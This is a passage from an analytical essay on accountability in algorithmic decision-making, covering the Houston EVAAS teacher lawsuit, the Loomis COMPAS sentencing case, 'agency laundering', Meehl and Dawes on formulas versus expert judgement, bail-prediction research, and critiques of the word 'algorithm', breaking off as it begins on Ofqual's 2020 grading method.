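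The last condition is that the district failed to account for its decisions. The authors argue that it told teachers they were losing their jobs because they were ineffective, which was probably untrue given the flaws in EVAAS. "Probably" is too strong for the evidence, since a noisy score can still be right about many people. But the court's findings also support the conclusion, because they show that the district could not have told a teacher how SAS arrived at her score even if it had wanted to. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it to the district. The district never checked the scores or paid anyone else to. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than a teacher would, could not reproduce them.

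The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew was wrong. In a list of frequently asked questions, it explained that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone. The district would have to pay for the new run, which might change every other teacher's report. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". Part of the explanation was statistical, because scores that compare teachers depend on one another. But refusing to pay for another run was a budget decision, and someone at the district could have been asked to defend it.

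The district said it dismissed nobody on the scores alone, because an appraisal also included a supervisor's rating of classroom practice. The teachers alleged that supervisors had to make those ratings consistent with the EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found enough evidence to leave the question open. If the teachers were right, the ratings looked like independent human judgement but partly repeated the scores.

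### How the Houston case ended

On 4 May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith allowed the Houston teachers' claim about procedural due process to go to trial. Procedural due process is the right to a fair chance to contest a decision before the government takes away something like a job. The school district had asked for summary judgment, which means winning without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. Smith refused this for the procedural claim and granted it on every other claim. Rubel and his co-authors go slightly further than the order when they write that the district court agreed that Houston had violated the teachers' right to due process. Courthouse News described the ruling more exactly, reporting that Smith had sided with the teachers by refusing to dismiss their procedural claims. His reasoning did leave little doubt that he found the teachers' side more convincing.

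Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have the samples tested independently. An appeals court found the dismissals unfair, even though the controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could question its director. Smith thought the Houston teachers were in at least as bad a position. They had general descriptions of EVAAS too, but "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their own scores. The district argued that a hearing officer was free to ignore the score, but Smith replied that this "beggars belief" given the district's official policies.

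The teachers lost their claim that EVAAS was not a sensible way to judge teaching. Legally, a policy need only be a rational means to a legitimate end, and Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools" even if the teachers' criticisms were all correct. The claim that survived was about whether a teacher could check her score, which is close to what Rubel and his co-authors care about.

No trial followed, and the lawsuit continued until the district settled, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), gives the union's account of the terms. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who has no independent way to test or challenge them, to set up a panel on teacher appraisal that included teachers, and to pay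 $237,000 in legal costs. By then it had ended its contract with SAS. Smith had suggested that the proper remedy was overturning the policy and leaving the trade secrets alone. None of the terms AFT lists required anyone to explain a past score.

### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

Rubel and his co-authors also need a case that falls outside their definition, since a definition that applied to every user of a scoring tool would be of little use. They choose the sentencing of Eric Loomis. The Wisconsin Supreme Court sets out the facts in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges but, under the terms of the plea, the judge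 could still consider them at sentencing.

The judge also had a report on Loomis's background with scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a similar group, and rates his risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. Northpointe kept secret how the tool weighs this information. The background report said courts should not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.

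At the hearing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment tools. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement, against a maximum of seventeen and a half. When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

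The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited future use of the tool. Risk scores may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision in the community. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the weighting of factors secret
- nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population
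- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- users must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change

In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack worried that even this gave judges too much freedom. She agreed that judges could "consider" COMPAS but wrote that they could not "rely" on it, and complained that the majority had sometimes used the two words interchangeably.

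Rubel and colleagues accept that the sentencing judge was responsible for the sentence, gave COMPAS some causal role in it and implied that COMPAS was reliable. They conclude that he did not use it to avoid answering for the sentence, because he gave reasons of his own and the higher court placed responsibility "squarely on the trial court". They say that one of his reasons was conduct Loomis had admitted, but Loomis denied taking part in the shooting, and his lawyer objected when the judge assumed that he had. This correction slightly helps their case, because the judge said openly that he found the prosecution's version more consistent with the facts, a finding Loomis could dispute.

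Other parts of the verdict are weaker. The higher court set its limits in 2016, after the sentencing, so they are not evidence that the judge had already accounted for his decision. It was also only after Loomis challenged the score that the judge said it had made no difference. And his other reasons were less independent of COMPAS than they sound. The COMPAS report listed Loomis's 12 arrests, his four new charges or arrests while on probation and his five or more returns to custody while on parole. A judge who cites a defendant's history under supervision and then his COMPAS score is partly counting the same facts twice. The seriousness of the crime is more plausibly a separate reason.

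The authors acknowledge one of the difficulties. The judge may have been confabulating, or finding his own reasons for a result that really came from COMPAS. They say that his explanation would then have obscured the tool's role instead of his own. But Loomis would still not have learned the real grounds for his sentence. They also imagine a judge who thinks a case through carefully and then writes only that he agrees with COMPAS, which they say would not adequately explain the decision. Their definition seems to treat this judge more harshly than one who follows the score and writes his own reasons afterwards, although both leave the defendant without the true explanation.

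### Do written warnings change decisions?

This defense depends partly on whether the limits work in practice. The Loomis case is discouraging, since the background report already warned against using the scores to decide on prison, and the judge still cited them when ruling out probation. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, which carries a ProPublica report, quotes the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, who expected that a high score would still make a minimum sentence or release much less likely, other things being equal.

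*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings experimentally. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the researchers gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty real past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. Rewriting the warnings in plain language or telling participants that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

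The researchers eventually got people to follow the advice less by combining strong graphical warnings with feedback and rewards for correct answers. But people then ignored the advice more often when it was closer to the truth. A warning like this may make people more suspicious of a score without helping them tell a good score from a bad one.

These were lay people deciding on bail, and none had to defend a decision before a higher court. Judges might respond differently, and researchers can run trials on them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, that used another risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Staff numbered the cases in sequence, and the judge received the score only for even-numbered cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the same trial to compare decisions made with and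 without the tool's recommendations. Researchers can use this design to test whether a score influences judges. To test the warnings, they would have to give every judge the score and vary only whether the warnings came with it.

Even if the warnings fail, a judge who follows a score is not necessarily laundering her agency. She could say that she followed it, explain why she trusts it, and invite the defence to argue that she shouldn't. But Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors, as the first Wisconsin warning states, so she can explain her own reasons for relying on the score but not how those factors produced it. The Wisconsin rule still gives defendants more than Houston's teachers had, because a judge must state some reasons they can contest, though it does less to ensure that she decided for those reasons.

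### Bias laundering, masking and the laundering metaphor

Bias laundering, the practice Ceglowski described, is narrower than agency laundering. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a policing tool trained on the records of a force that has over-policed Black neighbourhoods. Agency laundering can conceal such bias, but it can also conceal decisions unrelated to prejudice, such as the decision to end phlogiston studies.

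The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use "masking" to mean deliberate discrimination hidden behind data mining. An employer who wants to keep out a particular group finds a variable that screens that group out, then presents the result as what the data produced. Unlike agency laundering, masking requires an intention to discriminate. Rubel and colleagues add that someone can mask discrimination without vouching for the tool, whereas a launderer must present it as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the purpose.

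The delivery firm could do any of these. If a manager chose the four-point penalty because he knew it would keep mothers out, that would be masking. If the firm learned its weights from the records of supervisors who had made life hard for carers, and then called the result neutral, it would be laundering bias. And if the managers had a fair reason for the penalty but told applicants only that an impartial algorithm had rejected them, they could be laundering their agency without any bias. An investigator would look for evidence of intent in the first case, examine the supervisors' records in the second, and ask the managers to explain the penalty in the third.

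One objection is that "agency laundering" is only a metaphor and adds little to the ordinary complaint that people are dodging responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham first replied that they did not mean the phrase metaphorically, or at least no more so than "money laundering", which doesn't involve literally washing cash. In *The Responsibilities of Agents* (2021), they concede that it is a metaphor and defend it as a way to help lay readers grasp the idea.

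Their better reply is that the concept identifies a wrong that other descriptions miss. In 2017, ProPublica reporters found that Facebook's system let them aim advertisements at users in anti-Semitic categories. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles. Building such a system may not have been wrong, but the authors argue that Facebook still had to explain why it let the system run with so little supervision, and that its explanation about algorithms did not do so.

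This reply works because of the five conditions, and it would work as well under a plainer name. The laundering metaphor also does some harm. Laundered money comes from crime, so the word suggests that the hidden decision was bad, although the authors insist that the chair may have been right to close the programme. An institution accused of laundering may then defend the merits of its decision without ever explaining how it was made.

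The 2021 chapter also describes pre-emptive laundering, in which an institution sets up a system specifically so that nobody can hold the institution to account later. A company may also be laundering its agency when it appeals to the "responsibility gap" by saying that nobody could have foreseen what its learning system would do. But an agency might adopt a tool like COMPAS because its staff's own assessments of defendants were arbitrary, and openly acknowledge the tool's biases. The chapter compares this agency to the democratic chair. The agency has not hidden its decision to adopt the tool, and it has to defend that decision.

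They add that an organization can use a person, as well as a machine, to avoid answering for a decision. Some organizations have a person approve a system's results or correct its mistakes, but give that person too little time, training or experience to do it well. The delivery firm could give a junior manager the power to override the system, allow him ten seconds per application, and tell anyone who complained that a person had reviewed every case.

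## The defence that a formula exposes judgement and often improves on it

A junior manager with ten seconds per application is a sham safeguard, but defenders of formal rules doubt that a senior manager with an hour would do much better. For almost a century, researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and the formulas' predictions have usually been at least as accurate. The defenders also argue that writing a rule down makes its author's choices easier to find. If so, the secrecy that O'Neil complains of is the fault of the institutions that withhold their formulas, and going back to human judgement would make it worse.

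### Experts against arithmetic

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the comparison famous in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in her head, while in statistical prediction, anyone who applies a fixed rule to the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl was asking how best to combine facts, not how to collect them, so the formula could include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient.

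In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest such comparison they know of, from 1928. A sociologist named Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 people paroled from Illinois prisons, including age, type of crime and number of previous offences. He simply counted how many of the facts experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

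A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about each student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women, and less accurate for men. By 1954 there were about twenty such studies, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts.

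*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts on average. Grove and Meehl count 64 studies that favoured the formula, 8 that favoured the experts and 64 that were roughly even. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The experts' training and experience made almost no difference.

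In almost half of these studies, the formula and the experts were about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count these ties in the formula's favour because it usually costs less. That is a good reason for whoever pays the experts, but an applicant might reasonably prefer an equally accurate expert to whom she could explain an eight-month gap.

### Why crude weights can win

The psychologist Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) and argued that the formula need not even be a good one. The paper discusses linear models, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Dawes calls a model "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and "improper" if somebody chose them another way. The delivery firm's 2, 5 and 4 are improper weights.

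Dawes's best-known example concerns graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. Some years after admitting them, the faculty rated how well they had done. Dawes compared these ratings with the admissions committee's original opinions and with the scores from a formula that gave equal weight to a student's test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. He measured agreement by correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The correlation with the later ratings was 0.19 for the committee's opinions and 0.48 for the formula's scores.

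Before weighting measures equally, the user has to put them on a common scale. Dawes describes one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. If the user added the raw numbers, the ranking would depend almost entirely on the test, because its scale is so much larger. So the user first subtracts the average from each number and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely applicants vary. If the averages are 650 and 3.5 and the standard deviations are 75 and 0.25, the first applicant gets 1.33 for the test and −0.80 for grades, a total of 0.53. The second gets 0.40 and 0.80, a total of 1.20, and ranks higher.

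Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also built formulas that copied the judges. They worked out which weights best reproduced each judge's own predictions, then used those weights in the judge's place. Finally, they tried weights chosen at random, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against a person. These are the average correlations with the true outcome:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
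|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon faculty's later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A formula modelled on a judge's decisions can predict better than the judge, and the usual explanation is that the formula gives the same file the same score every time. A person may score it differently on two different days because he is tired or has just read an outstanding one. Suppose an admissions officer's usual way of weighing files, applied consistently, would have a correlation of 0.50 with later success, but a third of the variance in his scores comes from such irrelevant influences. His actual scores will then have a correlation of 0.50 × √(2/3), or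 about 0.41. The formula leaves out the irrelevant third, so its correlation is 0.50.

Crude weights do little damage because changing the weights changes a ranking only slightly. Suppose one committee ranks people by 2X + Y and another by X + 2Y, where X and Y are unrelated facts on the same standardised scale. The two totals have a covariance of 4 and a variance of 5 each, so the correlation between them is 4/5, or 0.80. The committees produce similar lists even though each gives double weight to a different fact. Weights fitted to data, however, also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes says they need at least 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula before they reliably beat equal weights.

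Consistency explains only part of the advantage. At Oregon, a formula that copied the committee's weights raised the correlation only from 0.19 to 0.25, and most of the remaining improvement came from abandoning those weights. The committee was inconsistent, but it also seems to have weighed the facts worse than randomly drawn weights would have. Among the Illinois judges, consistency accounted for more than half of the improvement.

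The famous Oregon result is also uncertain. Dawes could calculate the committee's correlation from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.55. The committee had also admitted all 23, so its ratings of them probably varied little, which tends to lower a correlation. The wider literature supports Dawes's view that formulas do better than experts, but gives less support to the crudest formulas. Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did not work as well as fitted weights.

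Experts are still needed. Dawes thinks people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they recorded did.

Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of predicting whether couples are happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they fight. In one study, all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they fought. Harford warns researchers to ask about happiness before couples start counting, because one woman compared her totals and decided to file for divorce. The study she took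 part in asked about happiness afterwards and found a correlation of 0.81 between the score and happiness, compared with 0.40 in an earlier study. A score can look more accurate than it is if people see it and act on it.

### A rule that anyone can rerun

Dawes uses a 1974 dispute over a new bullet for the Denver police to show how a formula can bring a judgement into the open. The police wanted a bullet that would stop someone from firing back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the proposed one would cause far worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets, which mixed up what a bullet should do with what each bullet did.

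Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the question of what mattered in a bullet from the question of how each bullet performed. The policymakers said that stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders mattered, and the ballistics experts rated every bullet on each. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The city council adopted the top-scoring bullet, which had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people. Somebody still had to propose how much an injury should count, but using a formula meant doing so where the other side could see it.

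In 1970, when Dawes proposed a points system for sharing out cuts to fellowships at his own university, colleagues told him "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later they adopted such a system because they realised they could not defend cuts based on intuition. The officials Porter describes adopted rules of calculation for much the same reason.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Discrimination by people is hard to prove because they can conceal their reasons and may not know them. If a firm uses an algorithm and keeps proper records, an investigator can examine the target, the data and the facts that the builders allowed it to use. She can also change one fact about a person and run the calculation again.

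Rescoring an applicant under the delivery firm's rules takes seconds. The applicant with an eight-month gap scored 9. Without the gap she scores 13, so she missed the interview because of the penalty. An investigator could rescore every applicant and count how many parents lost an interview this way. The investigator could not run the same test on a manager who read the applications himself. If he were shown the file again without the gap, he would remember the first version or know that somebody was testing him.

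Researchers who want to test human employers for discrimination have to work indirectly. Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent out pairs of invented CVs that differed only in the name. Narayanan (2022) recounts in *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination* that the CVs with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks. This was strong evidence about employers in general, but it could not show whether a particular employer had rejected a particular applicant because of her name.

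Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank, stated the defence more plainly in his reply to O'Neil in Cato Unbound. He compares an algorithm to a hammer, which raises ethical questions only when somebody uses it. He considers a wrongful imprisonment equally tragic whether a judge's bias or a tool's bias caused it. He agrees with O'Neil that biased data and bad aims can corrupt these systems, but fears that her readers will adopt "bias fatalism", the belief that bias is inevitable and improvement pointless. He wants governments to publish the code of every algorithm used to take away people's civil rights, so outsiders can check the data and the weights.

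Watney and O'Neil disagree partly because they use the word "algorithm" differently. Watney asks whether matrix multiplication has an ethical dilemma at its heart, but O'Neil had defined an algorithm as a system trained on past data to meet somebody's definition of success. Both want outside checks on tools that can send people to prison, so they disagree less in practice than it seems. Watney is more hopeful about what such tools can do. He cites New Jersey, where the jail population fell by 20 per cent in the six months after the state reformed its bail system and brought in risk assessment software. The reform included other changes, so the fall does not measure the software's contribution, though Watney may be right that the state would not have attempted the reform without the software.

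### What would jailed defendants have done?

Bail is a harder test than college grades. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses records of more than 750,000 New York City defendants to compare a learned model with the judges who decided whom to release before trial. New York law required the judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the study's main results means failing to appear.

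A jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody knows whether he would have. Judges also see things that aren't in the records. Imagine two defendants with identical files, one of whom tells the judge he is leaving town. The judge jails him and releases the other, who turns up for court. A model trained on the released defendants would predict that people with this file will turn up, and would recommend releasing both.

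The researchers got round part of the problem because cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The model picks 10 more defendants to jail, those with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90. The researchers can then count how many of the remaining 80 missed court and compare the total with that for the strict judge's 80. They don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the model chooses only among people the lenient judge released.

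In one simulation, following the model cut this "crime" by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Alternatively, the courts could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers also found that the model could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

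The headline figures are less certain than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. To reduce crime without jailing more people, the model has to release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. Also, no judge was following the model's advice. Two of the researchers, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), later drew broader lessons from the courts in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, arguing that social scientists should help to improve the tools used to build algorithms.

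Tools already in use do not always match these results. *Psychological AI*, an article on using human psychology to design algorithms, reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 variables yet predicts no better than inexperienced online workers. In the spirit of Dawes, the article proposes selecting a few facts and rounding their weights.

Judges who can override a good model may bring back the errors it was meant to remove. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use than other judges of facts unavailable to it and were less swayed by dramatic events. Abolishing overrides would prevent the other judges'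 mistakes, but it would also lose the knowledge these judges bring.

Sometimes a formula misses a fact that would be obvious to a person. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe an assessment for state-funded home care that asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. A human reviewer would have seen that the answer made no sense. Dawes would still warn the reviewer about making exceptions where places are limited, because a university that admits a low scorer for some special talent turns away a higher scorer whose own talents nobody looked for.

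### Checkable answers and chosen targets

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

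These gaps are much larger than those Grove found, but they support only the claim about accuracy. Dawes's formula was both more accurate than a committee and simple enough to check by hand. Nobody can check a modern diagnostic system by hand, although an investigator with access could still change a symptom and run the case again.

Diagnosis also suits this kind of test unusually well. Other doctors had already established the answer to each published case, so the researchers did not have to decide what a correct diagnosis was, as they would have to with "merit" or "need". Dawes's Oregon formula predicted how professors would later rate their students. If the professors had undervalued a certain kind of student, a better formula would have predicted their prejudice more accurately. Somebody had chosen those ratings as the thing to predict, and the fact that the formula predicted them better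 than the committee did does not show that the choice was a good one.

Barocas and colleagues call it "predictive optimisation" when an institution picks a target, uses data to find the rule that best predicts it, and bases its decisions on the predictions. They say the method requires good evidence for each criterion, which hand-written rules often lack, and makes the institution state what it wants. They cite a study of American housing authorities that put veterans ahead of households struggling to pay rent, without making clear why. The authorities would have found it harder to leave that choice unexplained if they had needed to name a target for a model.

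But a convenient target can replace the real aim. Ziad Obermeyer studied a tool meant to find patients who would benefit from extra care. Its developers had it predict medical costs instead. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they received less care, so the tool underestimated how much the programme would help them. Barocas and colleagues suggest that if the health system wanted to save money, it had chosen the right target, and the objection should be to its aims.

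*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes a similar choice in a recent model for predicting reoffending. The model counts convictions instead of arrests as reoffending, because the police may arrest people wrongly. The paper accepts that this misses crimes that never lead to a conviction. It goes too far in saying that everyone the data labels a reoffender really did reoffend, since courts convict some innocent people and the police still influence who comes before a court. Arrests and convictions are both defensible stand-ins for crime, but they have different errors, and predicting either more accurately would not settle which errors are preferable.

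In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Arvind Narayanan turn such problems into a case against the whole practice. They argue that certain flaws recur so often that an institution should have to show why its tool is free of them. Besides badly chosen targets, these flaws include data from a different population, limits on how well anyone can predict people's lives, and good predictions that don't lead to good decisions. In a bail case, for example, a model may correctly predict that a defendant will miss his hearing, but if he would miss it because he forgot the date, a text message might be enough and he need not be jailed.

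The critics' argument is strongest where predictions are weak and the consequences severe. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that a typical tool for predicting child abuse scores between 0.7 and 0.8 on a common measure of accuracy. Given one family where abuse later occurred and one where it did not, such a tool would score the first higher 70 to 80 per cent of the time. That may well be more accurate than a caseworker, and even a small improvement could spare some children from foster care. But the tool's errors could still cause other children to be wrongly taken from their families. The defenders can fairly reply that caseworkers make these errors too, so rejecting the tool means accepting the caseworkers' errors instead.

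### Who gets to look inside

Barocas and his co-authors also reject the popular reply that people are "black boxes, too". In their view, a scoring tool usually replaces an office that has rules, files and appeals, rather than a single person's mind. Offices have to give reasons because nobody can see into the minds of their staff. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with software and drops the appeals can't excuse itself by saying that the caseworkers were inscrutable. Grove's comparison of accuracy doesn't settle this, because an office can be less accurate than a formula and still give people a better chance to correct a mistake.

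The audit argument also depends on access, because a formula that could be audited in principle doesn't help a defendant if its owner keeps it secret. The Houston school district could not rerun its teachers' scores on altered inputs because SAS would not show it the software. Narayanan notes that ProPublica's reporters could measure errors in a risk tool used in Florida only because they obtained its scores, which the company behind it had kept secret, through a public records request. They found that about 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

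Even with access, an investigator can change the wrong input. The delivery firm's formula does not include an applicant's sex, so switching "female" to "male" would leave every score the same. She would find the disadvantage to mothers only if she thought to check the penalty for gaps in employment. Narayanan likewise points out that the CV experiment could not detect employers who rejected applicants because of their neighbourhood, since each pair of CVs gave equivalent addresses.

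An audit can also miss small biases that add up over time. Narayanan notes that about 7 per cent of the workforce at the largest American companies is Black, but only 1 per cent of their chief executives. He imagines a 20-year career with quarterly performance reviews, in which white employees get scores 2.5 per cent higher for the same work. Over 80 reviews, the advantage compounds roughly sevenfold (1.025⁸⁰). By his rough estimate, an investigator would need tens of thousands of reviews to detect a 2.5 per cent difference with any confidence. His model is deliberately simple and concerns biased managers, whom a formula might replace. But if the formula learned from their reviews, it could learn the same bias.

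The institution under suspicion often decides which data an investigator gets. Narayanan describes a paper, some of whose authors worked for Uber, that explained a 7 per cent gap in hourly earnings between male and female drivers without finding discrimination. It mentioned only in passing that women were 2.7 times as likely to leave the platform. The data could not show why the women left, because they included drivers' routes and speeds but no harassment complaints.

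Narayanan still does quantitative research and does not want to abandon numbers, but he denies that they can settle a conflict between values, and he thinks regulators pay too much attention to the harms that are easiest to count. One hiring tool he discusses gave a candidate an overall score of 8.98 after analysing a 30-second video. In an experiment with such a tool, a bookshelf in the background changed the scores substantially. Narayanan calls these products "elaborate random number generators". A regulator who checked only whether they rejected Black applicants more often than white ones might well approve them, because random scores treat both groups alike.

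## The view that the word misleads critics as well as officials

Critics who think algorithms hide prejudice and defenders who think algorithms expose it usually both talk about "the algorithm" as a single object that an investigator could find, examine and judge. Several scholars doubt that such an object exists in most of the cases people argue about. They think critics who blame the algorithm can lose sight of the people responsible just as easily as officials who use it to avoid blame.

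### A part that stands for the whole

Gillespie thinks that when journalists and sociologists write "algorithm", they mostly mean a whole system of which the algorithm is only one part. The system also includes the target, the training data, the software and the staff who maintain it. Staff seldom improve such a system by redesigning the algorithm. Instead they adjust weights and thresholds, and each adjustment is a small judgement that an outsider would miss by studying the algorithm alone.

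Gillespie sees some use in the shorthand. It lets a reporter question what a system does to people without first learning how its parts fit together. A critic who complains about "Facebook's algorithm" usually means Facebook, and the possessive makes it harder for the company to treat the system as separate from itself. But a platform may remove some obscene pictures automatically and leave others to its staff, so a complaint about the algorithm may concern a decision that a person made.

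Gillespie suspects that people are really worried about procedure, the conversion of social life into data that a person or a computer can process by fixed steps. An assembly line is arguably algorithmic in this sense. He does not oppose procedure, and he notes that people who face nepotistic or prejudiced officials often want more of it. Porter also saw why somebody might prefer a rule to an official's discretion.

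Ian Bogost, a game designer and professor of media studies, was blunter in *The Cathedral of Computation* (2015), an essay for The Atlantic. He invites readers to replace "algorithm" with "God" whenever they meet it and ask whether the meaning changes. Of his own examples, "Algorithms rule the world" keeps its meaning fairly well, but "Google announced a change to its algorithm" does not, because it names a company that did something. The test is therefore useful for finding sentences that leave people out.

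In a passage that The Living Library reproduces, Bogost lists what Google Maps depends on besides software, including satellites, cars with cameras on their roofs, the people who drive them, and privacy law. He considers it "sloppy shorthand" to call all this an algorithm. Michael Sacasas, in The Hedgehog Review's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, explains the two errors that Bogost thinks follow from it. People treat changes that companies chose to make as inevitable, and they forget that a computer's output is only one limited view of the world. Bogost also warns that even "algorithmic culture", a phrase scholars use critically, may be a euphemism for corporate power.

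Sacasas agrees with most of this but thinks Bogost is wrong to treat religion as the opposite of reason. He cites the historian David Noble, who traced religious hopes among inventors and engineers back about a thousand years. The objection weakens Bogost's history more than his argument, which doesn't depend on the theology.

### What engineers mean by it

The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who did his fieldwork among people building music recommendation systems, found that even engineers mostly didn't use the word precisely. In a passage quoted in Quartz's *The biggest buzzword in Silicon Valley doesn't make any sense*, he writes that "algorithm" sometimes meant whole teams and their decisions, sometimes the mysterious behaviour of the code, and only rarely a specific technical object like bubble sort.

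Seaver told Social Science Space that an engineer can use "algorithm" loosely without objection, but an anthropologist who does the same may seem not to know what he is talking about. He concludes that insisting on the strict definition is often a way of deciding who may take part in the discussion. This is awkward for anyone who answers a complaint about a biased system by explaining what an algorithm really is.

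Seaver also thinks that people's mistaken ideas about a system can become part of it. Suppose the users of a dating site believe it rewards quick replies, and start replying to everyone within a minute. They may be wrong, but the engineers now have to change the matching rules to allow for all the hasty replies. Seaver therefore treats an algorithm as whatever the people around it say it is, and argues that there is "nowhere concrete to point".

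That suits a music service that its staff change every week, and it is a sensible starting point for an anthropologist. It is less useful to somebody who wants a decision reversed, and it fits some scoring tools badly. The Stanford vaccine formula, for example, was a fixed list of points, and an outsider who obtained the list could identify the line that hurt the residents.

### How Ofqual worked out the 2020 grades

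England's exam grades in 2020 came from a method that its designers had written down in full, yet people still disagreed about what "the algorithm" had done. A-levels are the exams that many English pupils take at 18 to get into university. In March 2020 the government cancelled them because of Covid-19 and left Ofqual, the exam regulator, to find another way to award grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method in 319 pages.

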